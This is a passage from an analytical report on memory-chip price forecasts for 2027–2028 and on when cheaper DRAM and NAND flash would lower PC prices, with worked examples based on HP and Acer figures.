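CXMT could afford to charge much less. SK Hynix's operating costs were about 20% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the share is the same for SK Hynix's DDR5, and CXMT's costs are 30% higher, CXMT spends about 26 cents to make memory that sells for a dollar. It could halve its price and still keep almost half of its revenue as profit. It has no reason to do that while customers are booking its output more than a year ahead, but it could start a price war once they stop.

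## What price forecasts and orders have shown since September 2026

In early December 2026, DRAM contract prices were at a record high, and North American cloud providers were still placing extra orders. But forecasters had begun to predict when prices would fall. In July, TrendForce had expected them to keep rising through 2027, but by December it thought DRAM prices would probably start falling at the beginning of 2028.

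### TrendForce's forecasts from August to November

On 25 August TrendForce predicted that cloud providers' capital spending would grow by another 50% in 2027, after almost doubling in 2026, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. These figures are hard to believe together, because they imply that spending on memory would more than double while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, fell by 9%. If cloud providers spent $100 in 2026, $47 would go on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going on memory and $48 on everything else.

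TrendForce forecast more moderate price rises for the fourth quarter. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported in early October that TrendForce expected contract prices to rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND flash. CPUs had become easier to get, so cloud providers were building more general-purpose servers and buying more memory for them. PC makers were also buying heavily because they expected tight supply in 2027.

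TrendForce gave a forecast for each quarter of 2027 at an event in Seoul on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The last column of the table shows the compounded rises.

| Quarter of 2027 | Rise in conventional DRAM prices | Total rise since the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Second | 3–8% | 8–19% |
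| Third | 0–5% | 8–25% |
| Fourth | 0–5% | 8–31% |

The rises compound, so the price would grow by a factor of at most 1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05, or 1.31. Memory that cost $100 at the end of 2026 would cost between $108 and $131 a year later.

A week later TrendForce lowered its estimates of 2027 revenue to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND flash, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). It still expected DRAM to be in short supply all year, but thought contract prices might stop rising in the second half. If they stop rising then, and the forecasts for the first half hold, DRAM contract prices will be only 8 to 19% higher at the end of 2027 than at the start.

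Even then, average prices would be much higher in 2027 than in 2026, because prices were still low at the start of 2026. If conventional DRAM prices followed the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly figures and stayed flat after June 2027, their average would be about 43% higher in 2027 than in 2026. An analyst quoted in Edaily's *“반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점”* (2026) expected a rise close to that, with Samsung's and SK Hynix's average DRAM prices up 40% in 2027, and thought pessimism about chip shares was near its peak.

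On 27 November TrendForce published two scenarios for DRAM. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) describes the base scenario, in which price rises shrink through 2027, may stop in the second half of that year and give way to falls in 2028. 會原 (2026), in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？*, adds that the falls would begin in the first quarter of 2028 and affect every DRAM product. The scenario assumes that growth in server shipments slows in 2028 while memory makers keep adding output.

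In the pessimistic scenario, server makers cut their purchases and companies along the supply chain run down their inventories. Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, invest less or merge, and the US tightens export controls. Server growth then slows in 2027, and conventional DRAM prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of that year, only one quarter earlier than in the base scenario, though the falls would get steeper in 2028.

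TrendForce gave three reasons for its new caution. The US midterm election results might affect the pace of data-centre construction, Nvidia might change how it helps neoclouds with financing, and new US rules restrict advanced AI chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies. So far TrendForce had seen only a slight slowdown in DRAM purchasing.

### Why NAND flash should fall first

TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for all types of flash to fall from the second quarter, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

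The change began in the middle of the fourth quarter, when Chinese cloud providers started cutting their 2027 orders for data-centre SSDs. They did so because they were struggling to get AI processors, already held large stocks and were taking longer than planned to make money from AI. North American companies ordered more, but not enough to make up the difference. 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, also reports that TrendForce expects PC and phone makers to put less storage in each device to keep device prices down.

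Meanwhile, supply is growing quickly. TrendForce expects flash makers to invest $29.9 billion in 2027, 26.7% more than in 2026, and to produce 25–30% more bits. Much of the increase will come from stacking more layers of cells on each chip and from making more QLC flash, which stores four bits in each cell instead of the more common three.

SK Hynix expects NAND demand to grow by just under 20% in 2027. If supply had matched demand in 2026, output growth of 25–30% would leave about 4 to 8% more NAND than customers wanted. The market was short in 2026, so the surplus should be smaller than that, but even a small surplus is enough to push prices down. NAND makers also have no product like HBM, which DRAM makers can produce with their spare wafers.

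YMTC may add to the pressure on NAND prices. 권 (2026) reports in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* that the company shipped 14% of the world's NAND flash in the second quarter of 2026, making it the third-largest supplier, and that TrendForce has noticed it becoming more flexible in price negotiations.

### Why cuts in server orders have not loosened DRAM

At the start of the fourth quarter, some Chinese cloud providers also began cutting the server DRAM they planned to buy in 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American cloud providers quickly bought what the Chinese providers gave up.

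When a customer cancels an order, makers can still sell the chips if other customers are waiting for them. If makers can supply 100 units and customers want 110, a cut of 5 leaves demand for 105, so the makers still sell everything. The cut halves the excess demand, which may partly explain why TrendForce expects smaller price rises, and a second cut of the same size would eliminate the excess. The market also now depends more on a few North American buyers, and if they cut their orders too, it is hard to see who would replace them.

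Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that in the third quarter those buyers ordered more server modules on top of the long-term agreements they had signed, which was the main reason contract prices rose. DRAM makers' revenue reached $192.6 billion, up 24.5% from the second quarter, and SK Hynix's DRAM revenue rose by 43.4%.

Other reports describe supply getting worse. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% over the next two or three quarters. This probably describes the supply left for module makers and other buyers without long-term agreements. It cannot plausibly describe total output, because TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter and SK Hynix planned to ship about 25% more bits. If a maker keeps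 producing 100 units but raises the contracted amount from 50 to 65, the amount left for other buyers falls by 30%, from 50 to 35. In September, Han reported that Gerry Chen, general manager of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, also expected the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as memory makers signed more long-term agreements.

### Contract, spot and retail prices

DRAM contract prices had not started to fall by early December. The price of standard PC DRAM rose for an eighth month in November to another record, though weak PC demand slowed the increase, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted it as the tenth record month in a row, with the price more than double its level at the end of 2025, according to Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026). That increase is well below the roughly fourfold rise that TrendForce's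 quarterly figures imply for conventional DRAM as a whole, so Nikkei is presumably tracking a narrower product. Nikkei also found that some Chinese companies were putting off purchases because memory had become too expensive.

The contract price of the standard NAND flash used in memory cards and USB sticks fell in November for the first time in 23 months. Edaily attributes the fall to customers switching to other kinds of flash, partly because they could not get enough of this one. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the surplus TrendForce predicts had begun.

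Spot prices were falling for both DRAM and NAND. *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026) reported on 18 November that sellers were cutting prices to clear their stocks while buyers waited for further falls. DDR4 was the weakest part of the DRAM market, which fits what Acer's chief executive said in September about DDR4 getting cheaper. Nanya, one of the smaller Taiwanese makers that picked up demand for older memory, had still increased its revenue by 59.9% in the third quarter.

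The declines in spot prices were small. On 27 November an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip sold for $42.71 on the spot market, down 0.95% from the previous session, and a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip sold for $60.33, down 0.71%. The DDR4 contract price was $25 in August. Even if it had risen by a third since then, the spot price would have been nearly 30% higher, so spot prices could fall while contract prices kept rising.

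Retail prices were still rising. A 32 GB DDR5 kit cost about $675 on average in the United States in late November, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). The sixteen 16-gigabit chips in such a kit would have cost $965 at the spot price, so shops must have been selling modules made with cheaper chips. The spot price of DDR5 could fall by 30% without giving module makers any reason to lower the price of these kits.

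In the spring, TrendForce found that DDR5 kits had become much cheaper in the United States, Europe and China while contract prices held steady. TrendForce attributed the drop to a short-term adjustment by consumers, PC Gamer reports, and prices later set new records. The autumn decline in spot prices is a more credible warning than the spring dip because cloud providers were cutting orders at the same time, but contract prices for server memory would be much better evidence.

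### Other forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Counterpoint Research is slightly more optimistic for buyers than TrendForce. It expects smaller DRAM price rises through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from around mid-2027.

Higher prices account for most of the growth in DRAM revenue in Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. SK Hynix gives a much higher figure for the industry's shipment growth in 2026, roughly 25%, though the two companies may be measuring different things. If Counterpoint's figure is right, TrendForce's forecast for 2028 depends on a large acceleration in supply that had barely begun.

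Jeff Pu, an analyst at the Chinese brokerage GF Securities, expects the steepest fall. In his most likely scenario, DRAM peaks at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and drops to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. In his most extreme scenario, it falls 75%, to $4. If conventional DRAM had first risen to four times its price at the end of 2025 or slightly more, a halving would still leave it at roughly twice that price.

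HBM prices may help bring conventional DRAM prices down. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $864 to $1,584 for a 36 GB stack. By Micron's three-to-one ratio, the same wafers could make 108 GB of conventional DRAM, worth $1,728 at Pu's peak price. Conventional DRAM would bring in more money per wafer, even before counting the cost of stacking HBM. Memory makers have promised HBM to important customers and can't simply stop making it, but they would have good reason to put new capacity into server and PC memory, which would increase its supply.

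Investment banks also expect a strong 2027. Morgan Stanley forecast in September that cloud providers would spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, more than half of it on memory. Goldman Sachs thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to 第一财经. But in November the bank sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix shares because it was cautious about 2028.

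### Doubts about AI spending

Investors had become nervous before TrendForce lowered its forecasts. In late October SK Hynix shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, and the company had just dropped its plan to list Solidigm. But investors still responded to good news. Ganglani reports that the shares rose 10.9% on the day of the company's third-quarter results.

Share prices are weak evidence of when a shortage will end, because they also reflect interest rates, general market fears and expected profits many years ahead. Still, investors who were sure the shortage would last through 2030 would have had little reason to sell at such prices.

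The Bank of Korea estimated on 27 October that South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than it had forecast if big American technology companies curbed their spending on infrastructure. South Korea was on course to export more than $1 trillion of goods in 2026. The bank was not predicting such a cut in spending.

Elon Musk warned on 21 November that delays in getting data centres running could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital. But Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for Samsung's chip business, told a conference in Singapore that money troubles at some neoclouds were unlikely to threaten AI's overall growth, because neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market.

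That may be true of AI, but it is less reassuring about memory prices. If neoclouds account for 8% of memory demand and halve their purchases, demand falls by 4%. If demand only slightly exceeds supply, that could turn the shortage into a surplus, unless larger cloud providers bought the chips, as they did when Chinese companies cut their orders.

### How the forecasts compare with Chen's and SK Hynix's

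Acer's chief executive mostly gave dates for PC prices, so the table uses the date that his reasoning implies for components.

| Forecaster | DRAM prices stop rising | DRAM prices start to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | not given | towards mid-2027 (implied) |
| Counterpoint Research | around mid-2027 | not given |
| TrendForce, pessimistic scenario | not given | fourth quarter of 2027 |
| TrendForce, base scenario | second half of 2027 | first quarter of 2028 |
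| GF Securities | 2027 | 2028 |
| SK Hynix | not given | not given (shortage through 2030) |

Chen's date for DRAM looks two or three quarters too early under TrendForce's base scenario and one or two quarters too early under its pessimistic one. One likely reason is that he expected new factories to be fully available by mid-2027. In the spring, TrendForce thought large amounts of new capacity were unlikely before late 2027 or 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. For NAND flash, Chen may even have been too cautious, since TrendForce expects prices to start slipping in the first quarter of 2027.

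Forecasts for 2027 give SK Hynix considerable support. TrendForce, Goldman Sachs and the company itself all expect DRAM to be scarce that year. For 2028, TrendForce expects the shortage to ease, while SK Hynix expects it to continue. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the memory makers', but the chief executive of Micron, one of those makers, had already spoken of the shortage easing in 2028.

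If the price of every DRAM product fell for several quarters, as TrendForce's base scenario implies, that would count heavily against SK Hynix's forecast. But TrendForce's published scenarios end in 2028, so they provide no evidence about whether another shortage might follow in 2029 or 2030.

### How accurate TrendForce has been

TrendForce has revised its forecasts a great deal, nearly always upwards until November. The table compares its earlier figures with later ones. The November revenue figures for 2026 follow from the growth rates it gave for 2027.

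| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM prices, fourth quarter of 2025 | +8–13% | +18–23% (October 2025) |
| NAND revenue, 2026 | $147.3 billion | about $325 billion (November 2026) |
| DRAM and NAND revenue, 2026 | $551.6 billion | $889.3 billion (May 2026), about $1,007 billion (November 2026) |
| DRAM and NAND revenue, 2027 | $842.7 billion | over $1,280 billion (May 2026), $1,572 billion (November 2026) |
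| NAND prices, fourth quarter of 2026 | +15–20% | +8–13% (November 2026) |

The 2025 price revision is from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), and the May revenue revisions are from its *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026). The first NAND revenue figure appeared early in 2026 in I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. By November, TrendForce's forecast for 2026 NAND revenue was more than double its forecast from the start of the year. Its lowered estimate for 2027 memory revenue was still 23% higher than its May estimate.

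Its forecasts for the next quarter have been steadier in recent months. In early October it predicted that conventional DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, and it had not changed that forecast by December. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm, judged in August that a quarterly fall in contract prices during 2026 was highly unlikely, which looks right for DRAM.

However, TrendForce quickly brought forward its forecast of when the NAND flash market would turn. In early September it expected supply to overtake demand in the second half of 2027, TechSpot reported. Less than three months later it expected prices to start slipping in the first quarter of 2027. A similar revision for DRAM would bring the first price falls forward to about the middle of 2027, close to the date Chen's reasoning implies. But TrendForce's early forecast of 2026 memory revenue was about 45% too low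 by its own later estimate. If TrendForce is underestimating AI demand again, DRAM prices could keep rising well into 2028. TrendForce published no scenario for that outcome.

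## When cheaper memory would lower PC prices

A fall in chip prices takes months to reach the shops. Chen expected it to take about half a year, which looks about right, and PC makers may keep part of the saving. TrendForce does not expect DRAM prices to start falling until late 2027 or early 2028, so noticeably cheaper PCs are more likely in 2028 than in 2027.

### From a contract price to a shop price

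Suppose a lower contract price takes effect on 1 April. A PC maker buys memory at that price during the quarter and adds it to stock it bought at higher prices. A factory assembles the PCs, and the maker sends them to distributors by sea or, for more money, by air. Retailers sell their existing PCs before they need the cheaper ones.

Company accounts give a rough idea of how long a cheaper chip takes to reach a customer, because a PC maker's inventory includes both parts and unsold PCs. Acer's inventory in March 2026 would have lasted almost 16 weeks. If distributors and shops hold another four to ten weeks' worth (an invented range), the delay is 20 to 26 weeks, or about five to six months. ASUS averaged 154 days of stock, which would make the delay six to seven months with the same retail range.

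Moving-average accounting also spreads out the fall in recorded costs. If a company holds 100 modules at $100 each and buys 100 more at $90, its average cost falls to $95. After it uses 100 and buys another 100 at $90, the average is $92.50. The market price has fallen by 10%, but after two rounds of buying, the company's recorded cost has fallen by only 7.5%.

PC makers don't have to base their prices on recorded costs. When they expect memory to get more expensive, they can raise prices before the expensive chips arrive. When memory gets cheaper, they have a reason to keep prices up until they have sold the PCs that contain expensive chips, unless a rival with less stock cuts its prices first. PC prices may therefore fall more slowly than they rose.

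### Memory's share of a PC's cost

Memory and storage made up close to 40% of what HP spent on parts for its PCs in the quarter to 31 October 2026, up from 15 to 18% at the start of its financial year. HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, gave the figures on an earnings call on 24 November, according to *HP's AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (Alspach, 2026).

If the cost of HP's other parts stayed the same throughout the year, its spending on memory and storage per PC rose to between 3.0 and 3.8 times as much as before. For example, in a PC that had $15 of memory and storage and $85 of other parts, the memory and storage would now cost about $57. This fits TrendForce's contract prices, which imply that conventional DRAM prices rose roughly fourfold in 2026 and NAND flash prices more than threefold.

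### A worked example: a $1,000 laptop

The table breaks down the price of a $1,000 laptop before sales tax. The amounts are illustrative, but memory and storage make up 40% of the $700 spent on parts, the same share as at HP. The maker's gross margin is 11% of the $900 it charges the retailer, close to the margin analysts expected Acer to earn in 2026.

| Part of the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| DRAM | $180 |
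| SSD | $100 |
| Other parts | $420 |
| Assembly, freight and warranty | $100 |
| PC maker's gross profit | $100 |
| Retailer's gross profit | $100 |

This calculation assumes that the maker and retailer each keep the same profit in dollars when chip prices change. It also assumes that the SSD's cost changes in proportion to NAND prices, which slightly overstates the effect because an SSD also contains a controller chip and a circuit board.

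| Change in chip prices | DRAM | SSD | Laptop price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM flat, NAND down 20% | $180 | $80 | $980 |
| Both down 20% | $144 | $80 | $944 |
| DRAM up 15%, NAND down 20% | $207 | $80 | $1,007 |
| Both down 50% | $90 | $50 | $860 |

The laptop's price falls by 2% if only NAND gets cheaper, and by 5.6% if DRAM does too. The savings would be a quarter larger if the maker and retailer kept the same percentage margins.

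An 11% rise in DRAM prices would cancel the whole saving from cheaper NAND. TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to rise by 8 to 19% in the first half of 2027, so cheaper NAND alone will probably not make laptops cheaper that year. Higher prices for other parts could also cancel the saving. Parkhill expects processors to cost HP more in its 2027 financial year, and a 5% increase in the cost of the laptop's other parts would add $21.

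HP also has low profit margins to restore. 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026) reports that the operating margin of HP's PC business fell from 5.8% to 3.0% in a year. At those margins, HP's profit on a laptop it sells to a retailer for $900 would fall from about $52 to $27. HP could keep the entire $20 saving from cheaper flash and still earn less on the laptop than it did a year earlier.

Customers may instead get more storage for the same money. Evertiq reported in October that PC brands were putting smaller SSDs in mainstream models to save money. If flash gets cheaper, a maker could go back from 256 GB to 512 GB without changing the price. A comparison of laptop prices would not show that improvement.

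Adding the five-to-six-month delay to the chip forecasts gives approximate dates for cheaper PCs, assuming new contract prices take effect at the start of the quarter.

| Forecast | Chip prices start to fall | Savings reach shops |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, NAND flash | Second quarter of 2027 | August or September 2027 |
| Chen, components (implied) | Towards mid-2027 | Around the end of 2027 |
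| TrendForce, DRAM, pessimistic scenario | Fourth quarter of 2027 | February or March 2028 |
| TrendForce, DRAM, base scenario | First quarter of 2028 | May or June 2028 |

The first savings would be small in every case. If DRAM prices fall by 5% in the first quarter of the decline, the example laptop gets $9 cheaper.

### Will Acer's memory cost less in 2027?

Chen said Acer's average memory cost might be lower in 2027 than in 2026. TrendForce's price path makes this very unlikely for DRAM, because Acer could still buy memory cheaply in early 2026 but will be paying near-record prices at the start of 2027.

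The calculation below uses the midpoints of TrendForce's price path for conventional DRAM, with prices held flat after June 2027 and the fourth quarter of 2025 set at 100. It assumes that Acer uses the same amount of memory every quarter.

| When Acer uses the memory | Average cost in 2026 | Average cost in 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the quarter it buys it | 315 | 449 | 43% |
| One quarter later | 240 | 436 | 82% |

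Holding memory in stock makes Chen's claim less likely to come true. If Acer uses memory one quarter after buying it, its 2026 average includes memory bought at the end of 2025, before the steepest price rises, while its 2027 average includes memory bought at the end of 2026.

With no delay, contract prices would have to fall by about 9.5% in every quarter of 2027 for Acer's average to match 2026's. With a one-quarter delay, the memory Acer buys from January to September would have to cost less than half as much as it did in late 2026. Conventional DRAM prices don't fall before the fourth quarter in either of TrendForce's scenarios.

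Acer could still meet the claim by paying much less than the usual contract price. If it paid that price in 2026, it would need a discount of about 30% in 2027 even without any delay. Its long-term supply agreements might help if they cap prices, but a 30% discount would be remarkable while suppliers can sell to cloud providers instead. Sellers rushing to clear stock might offer a few bargains, but these would have to be well below the ordinary spot price. In late November, the DDR4 spot price was still far above August's contract price.

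Acer could also put less memory in each PC. If Chen meant the cost per PC, a 30% cut in memory would offset the 43% increase in price. Acer would make that cut if every PC had 16 GB in 2026 and 60% dropped to 8 GB in 2027. Chen said that about half the customers in Acer's sales channels were choosing lower specifications. But some of that shift had already happened by September, so it also lowers the average memory per PC in 2026.

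The claim is more plausible for SSDs, which Natsu's account of Chen's remarks included. By the same method, and assuming no delay, NAND prices would have to fall about 14% a quarter from the second quarter of 2027 for the 2027 average to match that of 2026. That is steep, but the expected surplus makes it possible.

Contrary to Chen's forecast, HP's Parkhill said memory and storage costs would keep rising in the financial year to October 2027, though more slowly than in the previous one. She has an incentive to be cautious, because investors punish companies that miss their profit forecasts. Even so, her outlook fits TrendForce's DRAM path much better than Chen's does.

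Acer's third-quarter results don't support his claim. Its profit margins improved while HP's PC margin shrank, which suggests Acer was still using cheaper stock, raising its prices faster than its costs rose, or both. Any benefit from cheap stock will shrink as Acer replaces it.

### What PC makers and IDC expect in 2027

HP expects unit sales across the PC market to fall by a high-single-digit to low-double-digit percentage in 2027 while revenue stays roughly flat, according to *HP Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026). If units fall by 8 to 12% on the same revenue, the average PC will cost 9 to 14% more. HP plans to try cheaper designs, different components and other suppliers before it raises prices. One early result is the $699 OmniBook 5 laptop.

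Lenovo had already warned in June that high memory prices might last into 2030. ASUS made no comparable forecast in its second-quarter results. Its large inventory would protect it if memory prices rose but hurt it if they fell quickly.

The research firm IDC has become much more pessimistic during 2026. The table compares its February forecast (IDC, 2026) with its December forecast, reported in TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

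| Change in world PC shipments | February forecast | December forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −11.3% | −13.9% |
| 2027 | Roughly flat | −11.2% |
| 2028 | Rebound | +4.0% |

IDC now expects PC makers to ship 255 million machines in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005. A 4% rebound would bring the total to about 236 million in 2028. IDC expects new memory factories to bring some relief in the second half of 2028, close to when TrendForce's base scenario implies PCs would get cheaper. But IDC thinks much of the new capacity will go to AI and server customers first.

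PC shipments may have fallen faster than customers' purchases. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that shipments in the third quarter were 20.1% lower than a year earlier, after a fall of only 3.8% in the second. PC makers and retailers had stocked up early to avoid price rises, then spent the third quarter selling what they had. Shipments for the two quarters combined were about 12% lower than a year earlier. Kang's *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint expects the decline to deepen to 27% in the fourth quarter.

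Brecher's *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops* uses IDC's figures to make the most alarming price forecast, that laptops could cost up to 30% more in 2027. New increases in chip prices could not explain a rise that large. For the example laptop's price to rise by $300, its memory and storage would have to more than double in price, but TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise by at most 31% during the year and NAND prices to fall. Laptop prices will probably keep climbing in early 2027 because retail prices don't yet reflect all of 2026's chip price rises, but a 30% increase looks extreme rather than typical.

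### Discounts while server memory stays scarce

PCs can get cheaper before memory does if retailers have too many PCs in stock. IDC said in October that worries about excess stock could lead to promotions and some short-term relief for consumers, though prices would stay well above their level a year earlier. HP also plans more promotions, after consumer demand softened late in its financial year. DIGITIMES's *PC品牌成也AI、困也AI* reports that higher prices are putting off customers across PC brands and making stock hard to clear.

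These discounts can't be very large or last very long. At an operating margin of 3%, HP could cut the average price of its PCs by only about 3% before that business stopped making a profit, unless it also cut its costs. Retailers can sell old stock at a loss, but they won't order more to sell at a loss. A sale in January 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that Chen's turning point had come early.

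Weak PC sales can also bring down the price of PC memory itself. Finished laptop modules don't fit servers, so a supplier may have to sell them cheaply if PC makers cancel orders. But it can put the DDR5 chips it makes next on server modules instead. The price of PC memory can fall below that of server memory for a while, but a large gap gives suppliers a reason to make less PC memory. TrendForce already thinks the supply of PC DRAM could shrink in 2027 as more capacity moves to servers.

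A weak PC market also frees little memory. If PCs use 15% of the world's DRAM (an invented share) and shipments fall by 11.2%, total demand falls by 1.7%. If demand grew by 25% a year, it would make up for that in less than a month. Putting less memory in each PC would free somewhat more.

A fall in AI demand would free far more memory than a fall in PC demand, but IDC doubts that it would help the PC market much and expects no rebound in PC sales (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*). The firm may be right about sales, since an AI slump could hurt the wider economy and leave people with less money for computers, but its doubts are less convincing about prices. IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of memory production through long-term agreements and orders. If they honoured those commitments, prices would fall furthest for other buyers, including PC makers.

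### Why average selling prices mislead

HP's PC revenue rose by 14% in its latest quarter while the number of PCs it shipped fell by 29%, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). Its revenue per PC therefore rose by about 61%. Businesses were buying more expensive machines, so the price of a given HP laptop didn't necessarily rise that much. Revenue per PC rose by about 71% for commercial customers but 35% for consumers, and even the consumer figure reflects both price rises and a shift towards different models.

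The average price of PCs sold can rise even when every PC gets cheaper. Suppose a shop sells 40 laptops at $400 and 60 at $1,000 in one year, for an average of $760. The next year it cuts both prices by 5%, but the maker supplies only 20 of the cheaper model. The shop sells 20 laptops at $380 and 60 at $950, and the average rises to about $808.

GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average phone price can also rise without any model's price changing, as the cheapest models lose market share. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, or from roughly 42% of all phone shipments to 19%. It also expects PC makers to abandon much of the low end.

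The price of the same laptop model, with the same processor, memory and storage, is therefore a much better test of Chen's forecast than Acer's average selling price. The average could peak in mid-2027 even if Acer's laptops were not getting cheaper.
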